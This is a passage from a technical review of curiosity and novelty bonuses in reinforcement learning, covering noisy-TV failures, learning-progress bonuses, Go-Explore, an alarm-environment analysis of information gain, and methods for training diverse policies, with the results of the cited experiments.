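| Episodic curiosity | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for each new map square | 796 | 795 |

Removing the gun hardly helped ICM, which still covered less than half as much as an agent with no bonus. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that it stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view. Walls are not random, so this part of the failure comes from the estimator and a better forward model might fix it, though no forward model could fix the attraction to a truly random channel.

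Episodic curiosity rewards an observation only if the agent could not have reached it in a few steps from anything it has already seen in the episode. A network learns to judge this from pairs of observations in the agent's own history, labelled "close" if they are at most k steps apart and "far" if they are much further apart. The system scores how close each new observation is to those in a memory of the episode, and gives a bonus if the 90th percentile of the scores is low. Using the maximum instead would let a few mistaken matches cancel the bonus. Changing the channel on a TV produces a new picture, but that picture is one step away from the last one, so the bonus is small. In mazes where the agent earned 10 points for each visit to a distant goal, this method averaged 24.7 points, ICM 11.2 and plain PPO 8.6. Training the network alongside the policy raised the score to 40.5.

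Another reply is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The method in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), called AMA, predicts both the next observation and how far that prediction is likely to be off because of randomness:

r_int = squared error − λ · predicted variance

For a fair coin and λ = 1, this comes to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In a MiniGrid test, choosing the action "done" filled about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states than without the noise, while AMA was almost unaffected.

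### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal was to reward the improvement in a model instead of its error. Burda and colleagues considered such methods too expensive to use at scale, because measuring improvement usually means running or retraining extra models. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks:

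- A forward model predicts the next observation.
- An error model predicts, from the current observation and action, the logarithm of the squared error that the forward model would have made before its latest update.

The bonus is the difference between the old error and the new one:

r_int = expected log error before the update − log error now

If an update reduces the forward model's squared error on a lever from 0.64 to 0.16, the bonus is log 0.64 − log 0.16 = log 4, or about 1.39. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 both before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. The logarithm makes the bonus depend only on the ratio of the errors, so an improvement from 0.0064 to 0.0016 also earns 1.39, although the model was already predicting that event well.

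Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified noise model, that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and that otherwise it is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. This bound doesn't establish their claim that the bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain, because it allows the larger of two bonuses to go with the smaller gain.

The LPM experiments used two kinds of noise. State noise is present whatever the agent does, such as a wall covered in static. Action noise appears only when the agent takes a particular action. In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, LPM visited the most states of any method under both kinds: 1,434 with a noisy wall, and 1,340 when standing idle showed the agent a random photograph. Without noise, an episodic method called EDT was slightly ahead, with 1,276 states to LPM's roughly 1,269. LPM covered more of the maze with noise than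 without, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

Another test used a version of the Mountain Car task in which one extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of the state space each method covered, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With action noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
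| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

ICM's collapse is the clearest result. LPM leads disagreement by six points, but the standard deviation across LPM's own runs was 14.6 points, so the top two could easily swap places in another five runs. Without noise, disagreement did better. AMA also lost more than half its coverage here, so its success in MiniGrid did not carry over. EDT, like episodic curiosity, measures novelty by the number of steps between observations. EDT's bonus stayed higher for random transitions than for predictable ones throughout a separate test with images of handwritten digits. LPM's bonus reached zero for both after about 150 training steps, and AMA's after about 400.

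In Atari games with a task reward, Hou and colleagues again attached random photographs to idle actions. LPM's score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down. The method that had scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs dropped to zero. On Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, LPM started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

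A learning-progress bonus fails when something is learnable but the forward model can't yet get better at predicting it, because the bonus is then zero, just as it is for static.

### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe how an agent can lose a promising place after finding it. In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then happens to wander into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still give a full bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the way there. It has probably also forgotten the route, because its network has trained for so long on the east maze. This failure, which they call detachment, combines forgetting with the ordinary fading of a global bonus. Slowly restoring the bonus would not reliably fix it, since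 the agent could repeat the same cycle.

Derailment happens when the agent has a reason to return to an earlier state but can't reach it. Most agents act partly at random to discover new things, and this randomness can also take them off the route back. If the route takes 100 exact steps and each has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the agent arrives on 37 per cent of attempts. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, it arrives on 0.6 per cent. With less randomness, the agent is more likely to arrive but explores little once it does.

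Go-Explore separates the trip from the exploration:

1. It shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. Screens that look the same at this size belong to the same "cell".
2. It keeps an archive with the best route found so far to each cell.
3. It picks a cell, usually one that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new cells.
4. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way. The easiest method is to restore a saved state of the game.
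5. It takes random actions from there and adds any new cells or better routes to the archive.
6. Once it has a good route, it trains a policy to imitate that route in a version of the game with random disturbances.

When Go-Explore was introduced, the best agents with novelty bonuses averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, roughly a quarter of Go-Explore's score, and none scored above zero on Pitfall under the same test conditions. Go-Explore averaged 666,474 on Montezuma's Revenge when its cells were defined by the game character's position, room and keys instead of by small images of the screen, and a similar version averaged 59,494 on Pitfall.

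These scores do not prove that detachment and derailment limited the earlier agents, because Go-Explore also differs from those agents in other ways. A robot experiment in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and only success earned a reward. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves, two of which had latched doors, and the final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. An agent with a count bonus over the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

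The count agent had exact counts, so a better estimate of novelty would not have helped it. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute its failure to derailment. However, Go-Explore could restore saved states and the count agent could not, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the archive and how much from the resets. A real robot can't be reset to the middle of an earlier attempt, so Ecoffet and colleagues also train a policy to travel to chosen cells. This approach works in environments with randomness and made exploration more efficient.

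### A bonus that changes during learning

Learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from past rewards, so the estimates go out of date if the reward keeps shrinking. Suppose the bonus for the nth visit to a room is 1/√n, and the agent's estimate of it starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each new bonus. The first visit earns a bonus of 1 but raises the estimate to only 0.1. The estimate peaks at about 0.30 on the eleventh visit, when the bonus has fallen by 70 per cent. From then on, the estimate is slightly too high. Estimates for states several steps before the room lag even further.

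Burda and colleagues give two reasons why a curiosity bonus changes. The forward model improves, as intended, but the features it predicts may also change as their encoder trains. Fixed random features avoid the second change and did nearly as well as learned ones on Atari games. The researchers also rescaled the bonus during training and collected experience from many copies of the game at once.

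The RND experiments of Burda and colleagues fit the idea that a policy needs enough data to learn from a novelty bonus before the bonus fades. An agent with a memory averaged 10,070 points on Montezuma's Revenge when trained on 1,024 copies of the game, but only 7,570 when trained on 32 copies, even after an extended run. The bonus faded at the same rate per update in both cases. However, the larger run also used about ten times as many frames.

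Savinov and colleagues found that the ICM agent's coverage of their mazes peaked and then fell during training. They warn that such an agent may pass its peak before it finds the first task reward. Random events and a fading bonus both affected the agent, so the experiment can't measure the damage from each separately.

Planning reduces the lag because the agent can recalculate the current bonus along imagined routes without new visits. This may partly explain why Caron and colleagues' agents solved their task with planning and failed without it. Go-Explore, at least in the version with saved states, avoids the problem during exploration because no policy has to learn from a shrinking bonus.

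### Using up limited resources

Some actions use up things that the agent needs later, such as fuel or ammunition. In *Efficient Exploration in Resource-Restricted Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Mountain Car where the car had to deliver goods to the top of a hill. The agent could unload at any point, but its stock did not refill until the next episode. An agent with a surprise bonus learned to reach the top, but it had usually unloaded everything much lower down, so it rarely found out what unloading at the top would do. It scored higher when it started with more goods, and did little better than random play when goods were scarce.

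An exact measure of surprise would still have rewarded unloading in an unfamiliar place. In principle, an agent that planned far enough ahead could work out that saving goods now would let it reach more novelty later, so the failure is partly due to the learning algorithm. The RND agent that uses its keys on the nearest doors in Montezuma's Revenge has a similar problem, although there the task reward is the main incentive.

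Wang and colleagues multiply the surprise bonus b by a factor that falls as resources run out:

r_int = [(I + α) / (I_max + α)] · b

I is the amount left, I_max is the amount at the start of the episode, and α controls how strongly the factor encourages saving. For goods, α = 0.25 · I_max, so the agent gets the full bonus when its stock is full, 60 per cent when half is left and 20 per cent when nothing is left. For electricity, which every movement uses, α = 2.5 · I_max, so the agent still gets 71 per cent of the bonus when its battery is empty.

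In a task where a four-legged robot made deliveries, this method scored 11.13 after 100,000 steps. None of the other methods, including NovelD and hashed counts, scored more than 5.65 after a million steps. Adding a separate reward for the remaining stock worked much worse than multiplying. Wang and colleagues explain that the two rewards can have very different scales, which makes them hard to balance. The method needs a designer who knows in advance which resources matter and can tell the system how much of each is left.

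### Seeking danger

The RND agent jumps over skulls and walks between laser gates in Montezuma's Revenge, and it behaves similarly in Pitfall. Burda and colleagues suggest that it may do this because dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. In a recording of one episode, they labelled eight peaks in the bonus as narrow escapes and four as lost lives.

Dangerous states can stay rare in the agent's experience because it either gets past them quickly or dies. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps of each episode in a safe room and one step above the skull. After 100 episodes, the count bonus is about 0.003 in the room and 0.1 above the skull. These counts are exact, so the fault is in the objective. The RND agent's design may add to the attraction, since its intrinsic return continues after death and it loses only the time needed to get back. The evidence so far comes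 from observing agents' behaviour, and Burda and colleagues did not test their explanation or a remedy.

Penalising harm, the obvious remedy, can stop exploration altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches for disaster survivors and loses reward when it damages itself. Early in training, exploring is much more likely to cause damage than to find a survivor, so the robot learns to stay put. Pitfall is similar, with 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. Agents without a novelty bonus learned to stand still or to walk back and forth near the start.

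An episodic bonus should reduce the incentive to jump over the same skull repeatedly, because it gives little or nothing for repeats within an episode. It would still reward the first jump in every episode.

### The alarm environment

In all of these experiments, an imperfect model or learning algorithm may have contributed to the failure. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues ruled out both causes by assuming an exact model and perfect optimisation. They derived which policies earn the most intrinsic reward under those assumptions, then examined how much an agent would discover by following them.

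Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent makes one permanent choice at startup:

- If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then goes blank for good.
- If it plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on. The agent's buttons control which digit appears and a fair coin decides the colour. The agent already knows this rule, so the display can't teach it anything.

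After startup, display readings alternate with alarm readings. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone could use the record from one to imitate the record that the other would have produced, whichever kind of alarm the machine has. An inspector can imitate a player by tossing a coin for the colours and copying the alarm readings. A player can't imitate the inspector's report. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so the best a player can do in the worst case is guess. For a policy that inspects with probability s, the error is

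(1 − s) / 2

It is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 1/2 for one that never does. Time does not reduce it.

### Why count and surprise bonuses favour playing

There are four possible readings, numbered 0 to 3, and the count bonus for the nth occurrence of a reading is 1/√n. A reading that occurs n times earns about 2√n in total, so an agent earns more by spreading its readings over several numbers. After inspection, nearly every reading is 0, so an agent that inspects earns at most 202 over 10,000 steps. An agent that always presses the second button sees 0 on about half the steps, with the rest split between 2 and 3, and earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection.

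For a surprise bonus, the agent receives −log₂ p for each reading, where p is the probability that an exact Bayesian forecast gave it. The agent begins with a 50 per cent belief that the alarm will never ring, 25 per cent that it will ring at the first alarm reading, 12.5 per cent at the second, and so on. The expected surprise is then as follows:

| Source | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Startup reading | 2 bits | 2 bits |
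| All alarm readings together | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Each later display reading | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The inspector and the player each get two bits at startup, so they earn the same bonus. One of the inspector's bits is the answer about the alarm and the other is a random colour, while both of the player's bits are random. The player then earns another bit at every later display reading. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the policies that earn the most surprise are exactly those that never inspect. A better model would not change this, because the forecasts are already exact.

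Some other intrinsic rewards fail too. Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence later readings, gives more reward for playing because only a working display responds to the buttons. In a separate three-state example, a reward for visiting states evenly led the agent to move to a random state and stay there instead of testing an unknown fact. A reward for varied actions and next states led the agent to test such a fact only a third of the time.

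### When information gain succeeds

With an information-gain reward, inspection is the better choice in the alarm environment over any finite number of steps, and over an endless run with any discount factor below 1. Random colours don't change the agent's beliefs about the alarm, so they earn no reward.

Without discounting, the preference disappears in an endless run because inspectors and players both eventually gain 2 bits, resolving all of the agent's initial uncertainty. After ten alarm readings without a ring, a player's belief that the alarm will ever ring has fallen to 1 in 1,025. Its average uncertainty approaches zero, although in the worst case it still can't tell a late alarm from no alarm.

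Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain without discounting always gives a higher score to a policy that explores strictly better, provided that

- there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and
- the agent's initial beliefs give every possible world some probability.

If some policy can learn everything that any other policy could, then the highest-scoring policies are exactly the ones that do so. The proof relies on every world having at least some minimum probability. If the least likely world has probability 0.01 and the average error is 0.0001, the error in any one world is at most 0.01.

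The result extends to some infinite sets of worlds. The initial beliefs must still give every world some probability, but they must also have finite entropy, and the set must be compact, which roughly means that it includes the worlds its members approach. The set of machines in the alarm environment is not compact, because machines with later and later alarms approach one that is supposed to ring but never does, and the set doesn't include that machine.

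How the reward measures a change in belief also matters. Suppose an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and the fourth never. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three one at a time earns 1 each, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers the option that teaches it less. Rewards for learning progress carry a similar risk if the separate rewards don't add up to the total amount learned. Viteri and colleagues show, in an example with two buttons, that a reward for improved data compression can also be highest for a policy that never presses the informative button.

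Sometimes no policy can learn everything, as when an agent can look at only one of two hidden bits. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always ranks a strictly better explorer higher, but prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score in general. They tried finite versions on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. One version led to lower errors than a close relative of information gain in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and they chose how to present the later comparison after looking at the cases.

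### From exact policies to trained agents

The theorems describe policies that already maximise their reward, in worlds with only a few actions and observations. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents. They point out that an agent may collect evidence during training that it would not collect under its final policy, because it tries many other policies first.

The theorem also depends on the agent making a single permanent choice at startup. Agents usually train over many episodes, and a bonus that counts state-action pairs across episodes would make a rarely used inspection button attractive for a while. The theorem doesn't rule out that remedy because it covers only a count of readings within one run. It doesn't include a task reward either, and an agent whose task depended on the alarm might inspect for that reason alone.

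Information gain is also harder to use in practice than in theory. The theorems assume that the agent has a complete list of possible worlds and updates its beliefs exactly. A method such as VIME has only an approximate distribution over a neural network's weights, so it can misestimate the information gain and cause the agent to miss the informative action.

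## Do novelty rewards produce diverse behaviour?

A novelty reward that works as intended leads an agent to visit more of its environment, but the agent may still learn only one way of doing its task. "Diversity" can mean that one policy visits many states (coverage), that one policy acts variably, or that several policies solve the same task in different ways (behavioural diversity). Each can occur without the others.

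### Coverage, variable action and different solutions

Suppose an agent has to get from a front door to a gate through either a kitchen or a garden. Each route is a corridor 10 squares long and two squares wide, so there are 40 squares in all.

| What the agent learns | Squares visited | Randomness per step | Routes to the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy that walks over every square before going to the gate | 40 | 0 bits | 1 |
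| One policy that always uses the kitchen and tosses a coin at each step to pick a side | 20 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Two policies, one for each corridor, that walk in a straight line | 10 each | 0 bits | 2 |

A novelty bonus depends on how familiar each state is, so it directly rewards coverage. It has no term for comparing different ways of reaching the gate.

To reward variable action, designers use the entropy of the policy:

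H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The sum runs over the available actions. H is zero if the agent always takes the same action in state s and largest if all actions are equally likely. Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, trained an agent with an entropy bonus in an environment with several paths to a goal. The agent varied its steps slightly but took the middle path every time. One reason is that the algorithm draws actions from a single bell curve, which can't represent "left or right, but not straight on". The more important reason, according to Rietz and Stork, is that the other paths are longer, so an agent that maximises its return ignores them. If something blocks the middle path, the agent has no alternative ready.

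A fading novelty bonus can have the same result. Suppose the kitchen route has a task return of 0.92 and the garden route 0.90, and each trip also earns 0.1/√N, where N is the number of earlier trips by that route. Even if the kitchen's bonus is close to zero, the garden is the better choice only while its own bonus exceeds 0.02, which lasts about 25 trips. After that, the agent always goes through the kitchen. It has explored both routes, but its final policy uses only one, and further training may erase what the network learned about the other.

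### Four rewards compared in MiniGrid

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni tested how different kinds of diversity affect exploration in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They chose one intrinsic reward for each of four levels:

- States: a count bonus of 1/√N, with hashed counts when the input was an image.
- States and transitions: ICM's prediction error.
- Actions: the entropy of the policy.
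- Skills: DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which trains one network to switch between several behaviours.

The agents learned four MiniGrid tasks with PPO. In Empty, the agent crosses a bare room. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key, open a door and then reach a goal. FourRooms places the agent and the goal at random among four rooms. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door before a blue one. The input was either a coded description of the agent's view or a colour image of it. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, with five runs per setting. DIAYN spent the first 25 million frames learning skills without a task reward, because combining its reward with the task reward had worked badly.

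Kayal and colleagues measured the task return, the share of positions visited, the number of different observations, the entropy of the policy, and the number of frames before the agent reached the task reward for the first, second and third time. The table gives some of these frame counts, in thousands. The DoorKey grid was 16 by 16 with coded input but 8 by 8 with images, so its columns aren't comparable with each other.

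| Agent | DoorKey, coded: 1st / 3rd reward | FourRooms, coded: 1st / 3rd reward | DoorKey, images: 1st / 3rd reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242 / 3,187 | 25 / 150 | 31 / 76 |
| Count bonus | 496 / 783 | 15 / 52 | 93 / 144 |
| ICM | 1,089 / 1,684 | 89 / 275 | 445 / 714 |
| Entropy | 595 / 3,301 | 2,479 / 6,875 | 27 / 125 |
| DIAYN, learning skills | never | 2 / 15 | 1 run in 5 / never |
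| DIAYN, then trained on the task | 2,087 / 2,517 | 29 / 70 | never |

With coded input, the count bonus reached the highest return in the fewest frames on all four tasks. With images, hashed counts failed on most tasks, and the entropy bonus did slightly better on DoorKey and FourRooms. Kayal and colleagues explain that an entropy bonus depends less on how well the system represents the image. But PPO alone reached its third reward on the image version of DoorKey sooner than any agent with a bonus, so entropy's advantage over counting doesn't show that either bonus was necessary.

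Many of these averages are unreliable. The count agent's first reward on the coded DoorKey task came after 496,000 frames on average, with a standard deviation of 550,000. The entropy agent's poor average on FourRooms is consistent with one run of about 12 million frames and four quick ones.

On the coded DoorKey task, the entropy agent reached its first reward sooner than ICM but its third much later, which shows that finding a reward quickly doesn't mean learning quickly to return to it. The count agent's actions quickly became less random as its bonus shrank and it settled on a solution. This is good for learning one task but leaves less variety at the end. The study doesn't measure how many different solutions each agent learned, so it is evidence only about exploration.

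### Why learning skills did not help exploration

At the start of each episode, DIAYN picks one of 10 skills, z, at random and tells the policy which one it is. A second network, the discriminator q, tries to identify the skill from the states the agent visits. The reward is

r_int = log q(z | s′) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill, here 0.1. If the discriminator is certain of the right skill, the reward is log 1 − log 0.1, or about 2.30. If it can only guess, the reward is zero.

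Ten skills that each stay in a different corner or beside a different object can therefore earn the maximum reward at every step. If one of them moves into an unfamiliar area, the discriminator may no longer identify it, and the reward falls, which is almost the reverse of a novelty bonus. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation, as their visits clustered in corners and other places that were easy to tell apart. On DoorKey with coded input, no skill reached the goal during the 25 million frames of skill learning.

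DIAYN did well in FourRooms, where it reached the first reward after about 2,000 frames, perhaps because the rooms are so alike that the same skill is useful in all of them. After training on the task, it also had the highest coverage on three of the four tasks with coded input, which surprised the researchers. A square counts towards coverage after a single visit, so coverage can be high even if the agent spends most of its time in a few places. DIAYN still generally had the lowest return of the four methods.

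Kayal and colleagues tested only one method for each level of diversity, and only in MiniGrid. DIAYN's skills were meant as a starting point for later tasks, so the results don't rule out that use.

### Novelty measured against earlier policies

To get a set of solutions, a designer can train policies one after another and reward each for differing from the ones before it. Zhang, Yu and Turk (2019), in *Learning Novel Policies For Tasks*, do this as follows:

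1. They train the first policy with PPO on the task reward alone.
2. They record the states it passes through, cut the recordings into segments of 45 steps and keep every third state. They leave out the actions.
3. They train an autoencoder on these segments. They make it large enough to overfit slightly, so that it won't also reconstruct behaviour it hasn't seen.
4. They train a new policy on the task reward and a novelty reward that depends on how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the new policy's states.
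5. They train another autoencoder on the new policy, add it to the set and repeat.

The novelty reward for a segment S is

r_novel = −exp(−w · smallest reconstruction error on S)

The error is the squared difference between S and its reconstruction, and w is 2 in all the experiments. A segment that one of the autoencoders reconstructs perfectly gets a reward of −1. The reward is −0.37 for an error of 0.5 and −0.02 for an error of 2. Because the reward uses the smallest error, a policy is penalised for resembling any one earlier policy. A single autoencoder for all the policies would have to keep training on old recordings to avoid forgetting them, and it might reconstruct new behaviour too well.

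Unlike an ordinary novelty bonus, this reward doesn't fade while the agent is learning a new route. If the first policy went through the kitchen, the garden stays novel for the second policy however often that policy goes there, because the first autoencoder never trains on the second policy's experience.

The novelty reward still has to be balanced against the task reward. Zhang, Yu and Turk compute a separate gradient for each instead of adding the two rewards. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the network's weights to increase the task return or the novelty return. If the gradients broadly agree, the update follows the direction that bisects the angle between them. For a task gradient of (4, 0) and a novelty gradient of (0, 1), that direction is (1, 1), whereas an unweighted sum would be (4, 1), which points mostly in the task gradient's direction.

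If the task and novelty gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the task gradient that would reduce novelty. With a task gradient of (1, 0) and a novelty gradient of (−1, 1), the update is (0.5, 0.5). A small step in this direction improves the task return and leaves novelty unchanged.

The table gives averages over five trials, each with four policies trained in the mazes and five with the robot arm. In the deceptive tasks, moving straight towards the goal leads into a wall.

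| Method | Four-way maze: paths found | Deceptive maze: successful policies | Deceptive robot arm: successful policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with different random seeds | 1.4 of 4 | 0.2 of 4 | 0.2 of 5 |
| Weighted sum of task and novelty | 3.8 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 | 1.2 of 5 |
| Two-gradient update | 4 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 | 2.4 of 5 |

Even the weighted sum did far better than repeated training in the four-way maze, so most of the gain there came from comparing each policy with earlier ones. The two-gradient update mattered more on the deceptive tasks. The weighted sum also needed its weight tuned, and the table shows its results with the best weight.

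If two good routes share their first stretch, the novelty reward penalises the second policy for following that stretch. The method also can't help if the task has only one solution, and Zhang, Yu and Turk note that different random seeds may be enough if the task has very many solutions.

### Thresholds and constraints

A designer can also require a minimum difference between policies. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, score each attempt by how unlikely its actions would have been under an earlier policy π_j:

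difference = −Σ log π_j(a | s)

A 10-step attempt scores about 1 if the earlier policy gave each action a probability of 0.9, and about 23 if it gave each a probability of 0.1. With a threshold of 10, only the second attempt counts as different. The system uses the task reward for attempts that pass the threshold against every earlier policy, and rewards the others only for being different. Once every attempt passes, the agent trains on the task reward alone, whereas a weighted sum would keep rewarding further differences.

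Zhou and colleagues compared this method, RSPO, with RND in Monster-Hunt, a grid game for two agents. An agent earns 2 for an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone, but both earn 5 if they meet it together. In 20 rounds of training, RND and ordinary training found only the safe strategy of eating apples. RSPO also found strategies in which the agents wait together in a corner, wait at an edge, or chase the monster, with chasing earning the most.

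RSPO's threshold ruled out repeats of earlier strategies, but the agents still needed a form of curiosity to explore the remaining ones. For each earlier policy, the system trained a model to predict the task reward, then gave the new policy a bonus where the model was wrong. Without this bonus, RSPO missed the best strategy, the chase.

Rietz and Stork drop the novelty reward. Instead, they bar the agent from any action whose likelihood under an earlier policy exceeds a limit, so there is no novelty reward to balance against the task reward. But the limit applies in every state, which could make it hard for two policies to start with the same steps when the task requires them. They tested the idea only in a simple environment with hand-picked settings.

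#### Training policies together or in turn

When a designer trains policies one at a time, an early choice can use up space that later policies need. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, prove that the loss compared with choosing the whole set at once is limited. If the designer trains M policies in turn and requires a distance of only δ/2 between them, their total return is at least as high as that of the best set of M policies at least δ apart.

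Any two members of the best set are at least δ apart, so a newly trained policy can lie within δ/2 of at most one of them. After i − 1 rounds, the trained policies therefore rule out at most i − 1 members, and at least one of the i highest-earning members is still allowed. The policy found in round i earns at least as much as that member, and hence at least as much as the i-th best. The proof assumes that each round finds the best allowed policy, which real training may not do.

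#### Requiring good performance instead

DOMiNO, a method that Zahavy and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead maximises the difference between policies and requires each to earn at least a fraction α of the best known return. It still adds the task and diversity rewards, but adjusts their weights separately for each policy. If the best return is 100 and α is 0.9, the threshold is 90, so a policy that earns 80 gets more weight on the task and one that earns 95 gets more weight on diversity.

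The choice of constraint affects which solutions are kept. A high minimum return would exclude Monster-Hunt's apple strategy, which is safe but earns less than chasing the monster, while a minimum difference allows it. A minimum return suits a designer who needs interchangeable good policies, and a minimum difference suits one who wants to know what strategies exist.

### How a diversity score can mislead

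All these methods depend on a measure of difference, and agents can satisfy some measures trivially. Fu, Du and colleagues point out that in a football simulation, one idle player at the back taking random actions is enough for a high score on a measure that compares actions, even though the team's strategy hasn't changed.

They also compare three policies that cross a five-by-five grid. Two follow similar paths near the diagonal, and the third follows the edge. A person would judge the two diagonal policies to be more alike, but a measure based on actions puts them 1/2 apart and puts the first of them only 1/8 from the edge policy. A measure based on the distance between visited squares gives 5.7 for the diagonal pair and 11.3 for the first diagonal policy and the edge policy.

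| What the measure compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Actions in the same states | Different actions may have the same result |
| Which states each policy visits | Two routes with no shared squares look equally different whether they are near or far apart |
| Average features of the visited states | Going left and then right can have the same average as standing still |
| Distances between visited states | The result depends on which features the designer includes |
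| Judgement from videos | It is slow and subjective |

Even a diversity score near the top of its scale may not be very informative. Zhou and colleagues used the Population Diversity score to measure sets of policies for a simulated humanoid. Independent PPO-based runs without a diversity reward scored 0.965, and the methods designed for diversity scored between 0.996 and 1.000. On the simulated cheetah the range was wider, with 0.033 for the independent runs and 0.359 for RSPO, but policies from the other methods often looked much the same in videos despite scores above zero.

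Fu, Du and colleagues therefore build the distance between states into the training constraint. In a small football task with three attackers, their method found six strategies that people could tell apart, and it found four in each of two full-team tasks. They gave the agents information about the players and the ball directly, so the distance between states had a clear meaning, which is often not true of distances between raw pixels.

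### Curiosity in evolutionary search

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a policy network, runs each copy for an episode and moves the network towards the most successful ones. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) add up a forward model's prediction errors over each copy's episode and count the total towards its success. After rescaling, the task result has a weight of 0.8 and the prediction-error total 0.2. The forward model trains once per generation, so a group of copies can explore a new area before the bonus there shrinks.

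This method found the reward in all six sparse-reward tasks (three mazes and three control tasks). Novelty search and MAP-Elites each found it in five. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent with the same kind of curiosity bonus found it in two, apparently because its forward model learned faster than the agent explored. The agents also used different learning algorithms, so curiosity alone doesn't explain the gap.

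MAP-Elites keeps the best policy for each type of behaviour, so a designer has to define what makes two behaviours different, which curiosity does not require. In the mazes, Le Tolguenec and colleagues used the robot's final position and velocity, with each number divided into 50 intervals, which gives 6.25 million cells. Using the full state of 36 numbers would give about 10⁶¹ cells. Including the full state reduced novelty search's coverage because the search also rewarded differences in sensor readings that had nothing to do with the task.

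To check whether successful policies solved the task differently, the researchers took all of them from one maze with several routes and plotted each policy's last 300 states as one point on a two-dimensional map. The curiosity method's points covered the regions that MAP-Elites and a related method had found, and others. This is evidence of behavioural diversity, but it rests on a visual comparison on a single maze. The points also come from the whole search, so a designer who keeps only the final network loses most of that variety, as happens with a single agent whose bonus fades.

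### Bonuses and constraints when exploration is hard

The newest robot experiments suggest that constraints fail when agents can't find a second solution. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained sets of policies to steer a rod through a maze, push a cube, press a button and flip a cube. With DOMiNO, the policies usually did the task well but in much the same way. All five button-pressing policies in a run often used the same part of the arm, although that part varied between runs. Using another part initially caused more collisions and lowered the return, so the minimum-return requirement pushed each policy back to the known solution.

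Skill learning with DIAYN didn't fix this. In the cube task, the skills moved the arm through the air in ways different enough for the discriminator to tell them apart, but the arm moved the cube in only one recorded episode. Restricting the discriminator to the cube's position isn't an easy fix, because early in training that position differs between episodes only in its random starting value.

Braun and colleagues instead search for complete movements first, using an evolution strategy that rewards movements for differing from one another. They then train policies on the best of these with DOMiNO's diversity reward. The resulting sets of policies scored about 1.5 times as high on diversity as the best alternative, with similar task returns. Without the diversity reward in the second stage, the policies became alike again, even though they had trained on varied examples. The method therefore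 needed both the search, to find different movements, and the diversity reward, to keep the policies different.

The same study offers only modest evidence that a constraint works better than a fixed weight. In the search stage, adjusting the weight automatically did about as well as tuning it by hand on most tasks, and achieved a higher return on the button task. A constraint is mainly more convenient, since "at least 75 per cent of the best return" is easier to choose than a weight that depends on the scale of two rewards. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a case study on testing an ice hockey video game, cites a finding that DOMiNO, which uses a constraint, fails to learn diverse behaviour in complex environments, and that learning its features alongside the policies can make training unstable.

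Another option is to multiply the task reward by a measure of diversity. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that sample several actions in one state and reward each by

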